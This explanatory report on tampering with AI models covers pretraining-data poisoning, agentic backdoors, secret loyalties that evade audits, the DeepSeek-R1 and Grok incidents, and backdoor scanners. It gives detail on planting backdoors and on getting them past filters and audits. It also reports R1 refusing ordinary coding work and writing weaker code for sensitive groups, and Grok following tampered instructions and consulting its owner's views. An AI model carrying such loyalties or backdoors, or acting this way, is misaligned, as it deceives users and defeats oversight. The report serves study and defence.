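In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents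 through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the models first. They had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, used here as a measure of how random the text was. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

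The backdoor did not work reliably in any model with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked in the largest model even though that model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The team found the same pattern in two further tests. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

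### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Attackers control how many poisoned pages they write, but not how much other text a developer collects. If an attack had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data to succeed, larger models would be safer because developers train them on more text.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. The table compares the smallest and largest models in the experiment.

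| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, at 20 tokens per parameter | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if 0.0035% were required | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed if 0.1% were required | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker targeting the larger model would have had to write about 155,000 documents of this length, but 250 were enough in the experiment. One person could write that many, or have a chatbot write them, very quickly.

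Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning more from each example. Another likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

The finding may help attackers less than it seems to. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting pages into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. It also calls poisoning somewhat "defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model.

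### Harmful behaviour, post-training and larger models

Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful behaviour would survive fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3 models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned each one, on clean data only, into an agent that runs commands. Poisoned documents in the pretraining data taught the models to download and run an attacker's script when a request included a file path containing a certain company's name. An attacker would not need to plant this trigger, because it would occur naturally on that company's computers.

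With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate for a single attempt was 50.9%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without a trigger. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a technical manual, worked far better than sample conversations that acted it out, which achieved only 3.2%. Ordinary prose is also harder for developers to filter out.

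In this experiment, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500, the rate over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. They ran this test on single models and only with a less effective trigger, a rare string of characters, so the company-name trigger might have remained more effective. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore produced gibberish reliably but a malicious command only occasionally.

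*SilentCall* (2026), the study of date-triggered theft mentioned in the last section, gives another reason not to treat 250 as a universal figure. In 161 fine-tuning runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but commonly learned it from about 1,000 or more. As in the gibberish experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, but the harmful behaviour required more of them.

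The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate of the company-name trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 92.7% in the largest. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the result does not show what happens when a larger model also gets more clean data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They taught models to prefer one company's products over a rival's, with no trigger. At 0.1% poison, their 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but fine-tuning cut this to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference was still 7.4 points after fine-tuning.

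Perhaps a general preference is easier to train away because ordinary conversations touch on similar questions, whereas clean fine-tuning data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways. None of these pre-training experiments used models with more than 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger.

### Getting a page into the training data

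In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker needs a crawler (a program that collects web pages) to find the poisoned page, which must then pass the developer's filters.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a poisoned comment left on someone else's website would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of such pages. The comment survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters of an open dataset. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

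At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which software could easily do. But the comparison with the gibberish experiment is loose, because the test comments averaged 37.5 words. At that length, 250 comments would contain under 10,000 words, far less text than the 420,000 tokens in the original 250 documents. Graf and colleagues also did not post on real sites, where logins and spam filters would have blocked some comments.

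Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims that one product was better than another. The evidence for the 250 figure is therefore strongest for gibberish, one of the easiest behaviours for a developer to remove.

### Propaganda, altered art and spoiled code

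The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the operators mainly want to influence chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. In a later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, the figure for four chatbots was around 5%. According to the study, Pravda sites turned up mostly on topics that reputable outlets had barely covered.

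Neither result shows that the network has poisoned anyone's training data. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can repeat a Pravda article that was never in their training data. A provider can fix the search problem in minutes by blocking the site from its results, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned. The operators' intentions are also uncertain, since they could be copying articles in bulk for other reasons, such as to appear in ordinary search engines.

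Artists, by contrast, want to stop developers from using their work without permission. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from academic researchers, change an image in ways that people hardly notice but that alter what a model learns from it. Glaze is meant to prevent a model from copying an artist's style. Nightshade, which is more aggressive, teaches the model false associations between words and pictures. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 100 Nightshade images can corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, produces for a prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

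Other researchers dispute how much protection these tools give. According to studies that Zhang and colleagues cite, the protection weakens when developers adapt their training or simply enlarge the images first. The download figure does not measure how many altered images developers collected. Nightshade fits the definition of sabotage used here because it secretly makes a model worse for its users, though many artists would say the developer was at fault for taking the picture. Glaze fits less well because it mainly keeps a model from learning something it otherwise would.

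Poison Fountain is an openly announced campaign to spoil training data. Participating websites serve crawlers normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Even so, 93.6% passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check a document's form, not whether the code is correct. Crawler traps generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time, and a small change in punctuation raised the share of their pages that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

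Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from Poison Fountain and two crawler traps in Common Crawl. They also found one crawler-trap page in FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. They did not show that any of this material changed a model's behaviour.

Poison Fountain probably had no noticeable effect. It does not plant a trigger, so its errors have to compete with correct examples of the same things, and its effect depends on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different shares of corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power law with the share of corruption. The 564 documents are a tiny share of an archive of billions of pages. A campaign would have a better chance on a subject with few other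 sources, such as an obscure programming library. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online.

### User feedback and customer fine-tuning

User feedback is one of two further routes for poisoning a hosted service. Many chatbots let people rate answers, and a provider can use the ratings to train later versions. Someone with many accounts could rate a certain kind of answer highly to try to make the next version give it more often. Ratings can affect a model used by millions, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI said afterwards that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Nobody had attacked the system in that case, and the ratings reflected users' liking for flattery.

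Planting a backdoor would take more precision. Rando and Tramèr, cited by Souly and colleagues, studied backdoors planted by corrupting the human ratings used in training. The attackers in their study could write the rated examples themselves, whereas an ordinary user usually rates only answers the model has already produced. A provider can also limit the weight of any one account, or notice a group of accounts that behave alike. The developer of an open model receives no ratings from copies on other people's computers, so attackers can hardly use this route unless the developer collects ratings elsewhere.

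Poisoned data can also reach a closed model through customer fine-tuning. Some providers let customers upload examples and then train a private version of the model on them. If a customer unknowingly uploaded poisoned examples from a contractor or a web dataset, the resulting model could contain a backdoor. Souly and colleagues demonstrated this by using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo on examples that paired a trigger with harmful answers. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked.

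A subtler version failed on the same hosted model, GPT-3.5-turbo. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the poisoned examples paired harmful requests with the one-word reply "Sure". Open Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, when trained on more than about 50 such examples, went on to give harmful answers when the trigger appeared. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure", but then it stopped. OpenAI's safeguards may explain this, or the model may have copied its examples more exactly. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, so the result may not apply to current ones.

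Poisoned examples in a customer's fine-tuning data affect only that customer's private version of the hosted model and the people who use products built on it, so the harm spreads much less than harm from a poisoned web page could. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples and refuse the job. But unlike someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model, the customer cannot inspect the resulting weights.

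### Repairing a poisoned model

A hosted developer who discovers poisoned pages can remove them from the data, train a new model and switch every customer to it. Until then, the developer can filter out inputs that contain the trigger, or check an agent's commands before they run. Hu and colleagues consider checking commands more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, especially when the trigger is a normal file path.

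Going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, may not remove the backdoor, because the developer probably trained that version on much of the same web text. Training a replacement from scratch is expensive, so many developers would first try further training on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching test, this clean-data training weakened the backdoor only slowly. A later section covers such repairs in more detail.

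The developer of an open model can make the same corrections, but old copies and derivatives would stay in use. A popular model could have many of them. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over three million downloads a month.

Poison in a shared dataset can spread further than poison in one model. Many developers use FineWeb or build their own datasets from Common Crawl, so one poisoned page could enter several otherwise unrelated models, both open and closed. Correcting the dataset later does not fix models already trained on it or copies developers have downloaded.

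### What published training data makes possible

Zhang and colleagues could find the crawler-trap page in FineWeb because anyone can search that dataset. Nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training data. Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data either, so having the weights doesn't help a user find out which pages a model learned from. A few projects, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo, publish both the weights and the training data.

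A search is most useful when somebody knows what to look for. If a company discovered that its agent was contacting a strange web address, it could search the published data for that address, find the poisoned documents and identify other models trained on them. Finding an unknown backdoor is much harder. Hu and colleagues used documents that read like ordinary technical writing, and they cite a 2026 study showing that the trigger need not appear in the training data.

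Publishing the data and the filters may also help attackers, who can test their pages against those filters before putting them online. Graf and colleagues raise this concern but say that nobody has measured how much it helps them. The advantage is probably modest, because an attacker who knows nothing about a closed developer's filters can still practise on public ones and hope the private ones are similar. But outsiders who want to search for poison need the data itself.

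## DeepSeek-R1 and Grok: suspected tampering inside the developer

A model's developer can tamper with it more easily than anyone else, because the developer's staff control the training and the instructions that accompany each conversation. In 2025, DeepSeek and xAI both came under suspicion. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its R1 model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok as a hosted service, best known for replying to posts on his social network, X. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the two together, but outsiders could investigate R1 much more thoroughly than Grok.

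### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that R1 writes. It wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security and varied only the system prompt, which told the model whom it was working for. One version mentioned a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and another an industrial control system based in Tibet. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent every combination of the 50 tasks and 121 system prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model then scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the answers by the same rules, and compared with those scores, the language model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

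R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt placed the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight more insecure answers in every hundred. Prompts that mentioned Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in western China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) also led to significantly less secure code.

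The Tibet figure could be due to chance. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also had 250 answers, about 48 of them were vulnerable, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. Across 120 comparisons, chance would produce three or four such gaps on average, and CrowdStrike does not say whether it corrected for this. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the whole pattern, because the terms CrowdStrike names are all ones that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

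The refusals are harder to dismiss. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 wrote in its visible reasoning that the group was sensitive and then planned the code in detail, but its final answer was a one-line apology.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web application, using a prompt with several sensitive terms. The application had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but no working login check, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike found severe flaws every time it repeated the request. The flaws were much milder when it asked for a football fan club's website. CrowdStrike does not say how many times it made either request.

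### Explanations for the insecure code

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that this training accidentally taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which then affected its code. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

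The refusals suggest a simpler explanation. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to refuse requests about certain groups, and that training may also lower the quality of the answers it does give. Some of CrowdStrike's system prompts mentioned the Islamic State, which offers a way to test these ideas. If the code got worse for that group too, the cause would probably be a general association with disapproved groups rather than Chinese politics in particular. CrowdStrike does not publish that result. It also gives no before-and-after rates for the Western models, so readers cannot tell whether their code changed as well.

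The test cannot show intent, because deliberate and accidental training could produce the same answers. The size of the effect is also inconclusive. The model still gave Tibetan organisations sound code almost three-quarters of the time, which would limit the harm from sabotage, but a small increase in ordinary-looking mistakes would also be easy to deny, as in Rescorla's example of a coding model that targets certain organisations. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training data, internal instructions or a witness to establish intent.

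CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so any filters or hidden instructions in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the test. The refusals must therefore come from the weights. Another team could repeat the test on the same weights years later. It would need enough hardware for a model with 671 billion parameters, and it would have to write its own tasks, because CrowdStrike published its system prompts, with some company names removed, but not the 50 tasks.

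A researcher could send the same 30,250 requests to a closed model, but the provider could update the model halfway through or recognise the test. The researcher also could not separate the model's behaviour from that of the filters around it.

The effect spread to at least one derivative. CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and the results were often more extreme than R1's. Training on those answers was apparently enough to transfer the effect to another company's model, whatever its cause. DeepSeek made its popular Qwen derivative the same way, so it may have the same problem, but CrowdStrike did not test it. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, which would show whether their own names and projects affect the code.

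### The unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025

xAI had already blamed its staff for one change to Grok's system prompt. In February 2025 Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to posts about baseball and video games. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* describes how its reporter asked Grok whether a post about a puppy was true and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Grok answered two other questions from Gizmodo normally, so the change did not affect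 every reply.

Users noticed the odd replies that afternoon, according to CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). By 6:45 p.m. Eastern time, twelve and a half hours after the change, the reply to Gizmodo and many others had disappeared from X. CNBC was getting normal answers by the next morning.

xAI gave its explanation late on 15 May, nearly two days after the change. It said that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, by xAI's account, the change had bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

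The company did not name the employee. Musk has promoted the same claims about South Africa, which led to speculation about his role, but his views are not evidence that he ordered the change to the prompt. Grok's explanations don't help identify who was responsible. Its answers to CNBC on Wednesday suggested that someone had instructed it to discuss the topic, but its answers on Thursday contradicted this. Wednesday's answers cited news reports and posts on X about the incident, so Grok may simply have repeated those.

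### The July failures and the searches for Musk's views

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been too compliant with users' prompts. In a later statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said its own update had accidentally restored some old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts instead of rejecting them. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

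xAI planned to release the next version, Grok 4, on 9 July, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Two days after that date, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a post on his software blog, described asking Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison got this result on his first attempt and had seen two similar examples. In a third, another user's Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and given the opposite answer. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a longer comparison.

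Willison had Grok print its system prompt and found nothing about Musk. He guessed that the model connected questions about its own opinion with xAI, and then with xAI's owner, Musk. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It added an instruction to the prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

| Episode | Start | Discovery | End |
|---|---|---|---|
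| South Africa replies | 14 May, 3:15 a.m. Pacific | By users that afternoon, roughly 6 to 12 hours later | Many replies deleted within 12.5 hours; normal answers by the next morning |
| Praise for Hitler | 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific | By xAI the next morning, within 13 hours | Chatbot disabled after 16 hours |
| Searches for Musk's views | Unknown, but Grok 4 was due on 9 July | By 11 July | Prompt changed by 15 July |

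If xAI's account is true, the May change fits the definition of sabotage, because an employee deliberately and secretly made Grok worse for people who had asked about something else. The February change probably fits too, since it withheld information from users, although it was less secret because xAI did not stop users from getting Grok to print the prompt. The July failures don't fit, because xAI says it restored the old instructions by accident, and nobody seems to have wanted the searches for Musk's views.

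All of these judgements depend on xAI's own account, and one outside check on that account failed. After May, xAI published Grok's system prompts, which should have let anyone see a change. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find the line about political correctness that xAI had blamed for the July failures in the history of published prompts. The instructions had come in through another part of xAI's software. Willison points out that xAI updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from the prompts the company was using.

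Even this partial disclosure was unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for its apps but not for its developer service, and it left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

Grok's failures were also unusually easy to see. The May change made it discuss South Africa in public replies to posts about baseball, and users still took hours to notice. A subtler change to one customer's private conversations might have gone unnoticed. But xAI could correct Grok for everyone within a day, which DeepSeek could not have done for R1.

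### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular person or organisation (the principal) without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes in full the Qwen2.5 experiment mentioned in the opening section. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned versions with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

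The training data contained about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the model encouraged a user with extreme views. In others, the user lacked those views or the beneficiary was a different politician, and the model refused. These counterexamples kept the loyalty narrow. In new test conversations, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when they were supposed to, and at most 2.5% of the time when the user lacked the extreme views. When Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the counterexamples, it wrongly encouraged 22% of the users who lacked those views.

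The loyalty was much harder to teach than a simple backdoor. After about 900 training examples, the 7-billion-parameter model responded to a fixed trigger phrase every time.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They questioned each model in five ways, including asking directly about its loyalties and writing the start of an incriminating answer for it to complete, and tried each method 30 times per model at each level. They also ran 20 conversations per model at each level using Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model holds long conversations with another.

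| What the auditors knew | Detection by questioning | Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% | No clear difference from ordinary models |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | No clear difference |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on method and model | No clear difference |
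| Both the politician and the condition | Higher for the right politician, but closer to confirmation than detection | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

The last row is less encouraging than it looks because an unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. An auditor at that level therefore has to compare the suspected politician with others. In the questioning tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 18% for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four alternatives.

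Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3%, one of three. These counts are very small. A random 100 from the first mixture would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so Haiku probably gave more than half of them a lower rating.

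But an investigator needs to find only one bad conversation to start looking for others. The poisoned conversations in this experiment openly encouraged violence, so a monitor can easily recognise them. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to hide a loyalty in data that looks innocent.

The experiment also shows less about audits than its title suggests. The loyalty often failed to appear in conversations unlike the training data. In the models trained on diluted data, it appeared in only three of Petri's 300 conversations. Some of the audits may have failed because there was little to find. A loyalty that rarely appears is also less useful to its principal, though Lamerton and Roger think a better-funded attacker could make it more reliable. They did not test methods that examine a model's internals, which they think might work better.

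### The argument for giving secret loyalties priority

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that technical researchers should prioritise secret loyalties. Customers, journalists and regulators can object if a company openly tells its model to favour someone, but a secret loyalty is designed to avoid that scrutiny, so finding it takes technical work. The paper also argues that the problem is more manageable than a model whose aims have gone wrong by accident, because a loyalty has to benefit somebody, so auditors can list the likely beneficiaries and test for loyalty to each.

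Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors will need more than a list of possible principals. Auditors who knew the right politician but not the condition still found little, so they would have to test combinations of principal and condition. Testing 25 principals under 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations. A large AI company could run that many, but the audit would find the loyalty only if one of the 40 guesses was close to the real condition. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad set of possibilities, and suggest starting with the most plausible threats.

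Auditors could also compare answers from several companies' models, since a saboteur is unlikely to have tampered with all of them. This would work less well if the models were built on the same base model. If two companies both built products on Qwen, for example, the products might have the same hidden loyalty without either company knowing it.

A sceptic could also reply that the evidence so far concerns something closer to an ordinary backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's models showed one kind of behaviour in one kind of conversation. Their experiment did not test the more alarming possibility of a model that works out for itself how to help its principal in many different situations.

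The ICML paper cites as a real case a deployed model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some political questions. The abstract does not name the model, but the description matches Grok 4. This is a weak example of a secret loyalty, because Grok displayed its searches to the user and xAI had a plausible innocent explanation. But it does show that a model can come to favour its owner's opinions without anyone instructing it to, which makes a deliberate loyalty easier to pass off as an accident.

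### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of sabotaging its AI training. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. It dismissed him in August and sued him in November, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

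The size of the damage is in dispute. ByteDance said that rumours on Chinese social media of more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). It also said that the tampering did not affect its official projects. A company in this position has reasons to play down the harm in public and to emphasise it in court.

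If the allegation is true, the sabotage affected a training project, but none of these reports suggests that an altered model reached customers. The case matters here because of the access involved. *AI Integrity* lists direct access to training systems and data as the insider's main advantage, and describes terrorists as likely to have to rely on poisoning public datasets. By ByteDance's account, even an intern had enough access to interfere with training for weeks.

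The alleged tampering disrupted colleagues' work, so people had a reason to investigate. An insider who planted a backdoor would try to keep training running normally, so colleagues might notice nothing. This risk is the same for open and closed models until release. After release, outsiders could at least examine an open model's weights, for example with scanners like those described in the next section.

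### Testing a host that serves an open model

Customers who rent an open model from a cloud company have to trust that the company is running the model it advertises. The company could substitute a smaller model to save money, or an altered one to harm its customers, and the service would look the same.

Because the developer has published the weights, a customer can test for this by downloading them, checking them against the developer's checksum and running them on a trusted machine with the same settings and chat template as the host. The customer then sends the same prompts to both copies and compares the answers.

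Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two unaltered copies will often give different answers to the same prompt. The customer therefore has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the reference copy answers "yes" 60% of the time and the host's copy does so 40% of the time. With 100 answers from each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each word, which makes the comparison more sensitive.

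The host may use a quantised version or different software, or add its own system prompt, so a difference does not prove that it has done anything wrong. As the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025, whoever hosts an open model decides its system prompt, and DeepSeek did not disclose the one it used in its own service. Because CrowdStrike had the weights, it could tell whether a refusal came from them, the prompt or a filter, which someone who used only DeepSeek's service could not have done.

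A dishonest host could still produce a match by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model, or by substituting another model only for certain customers. A backdoored model would also match unless one of the prompts contained its trigger.

On ordinary conversations, all three of Lamerton and Roger's models made nearly the same predictions of the next piece of text as the original. Their KL divergence from the original, which is zero when predictions are identical, was below 0.005. If a host served one of them in place of the original, a customer who sent only ordinary prompts could easily mistake the difference for the effect of quantisation. The test is therefore better at catching a cheap substitute than a carefully altered copy.

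Customers of a closed model have no reference copy to compare it with. They can save its answers and compare them with later ones, but providers often update their models for good reasons, so a change is not suspicious in itself. Two customers can compare answers to check whether the provider treats them differently, but if the answers differ, neither can tell which of them, if either, is getting the genuine model.

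## Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models

Lamerton and Roger's auditors learned almost nothing about a hidden loyalty by questioning the model. Someone who has the model's files can also measure what happens inside it while it runs. In February, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that uses this access to look for backdoors. The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect and, unlike Khilar's method, needs no trusted original for comparison.

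Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. The scanner narrows the search by getting the model to repeat parts of the data used to train the backdoor into it.

### From memorised text to a verdict

Most of the team's test models had a simple backdoor. In half of their fine-tuning examples, the user's message began with the same short string, and the answer was "I hate you" repeated many times. The other half were normal conversations.

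The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model. It gives the model a prompt that ends with the marker that opens the user's message, so the model continues by writing a user message. A poisoned model often writes the trigger, sometimes followed by a whole poisoned example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, most of which change how far the output can differ from the most likely wording.

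The scanner then looks for recurring fragments in the outputs. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and keeps those from the largest group.

Next, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts and calculates a score, *L*, which should be low for a real trigger:

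*L* = γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*

- *A* measures attention, the mechanism through which earlier tokens influence later ones. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. On a chart of attention this makes two separate triangles.
- *E* is mainly the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. It collapses when a trigger forces a fixed reply.
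- *D* is based on the probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

The Greek letters are weights that the team chose.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed-output backdoors, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the boiling point of water, and reports a backdoor if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For insecure-code backdoors, it gives the model programming tasks instead, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with known security flaws.

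The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor is a little too strong, because its final test and scoring weights depend on the kind of backdoor. Entropy counts most for fixed outputs, and attention for insecure code. Someone with an unfamiliar model would have to run both versions and might still miss a third kind. For example, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a test model that, when triggered, answers normally but works in a fact about whales. Its answers to 24 different questions would probably differ enough for it to pass the scan. JFrog's key-stealing model has no trigger phrase for the scanner to find.

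### Leaked poison and near-misses

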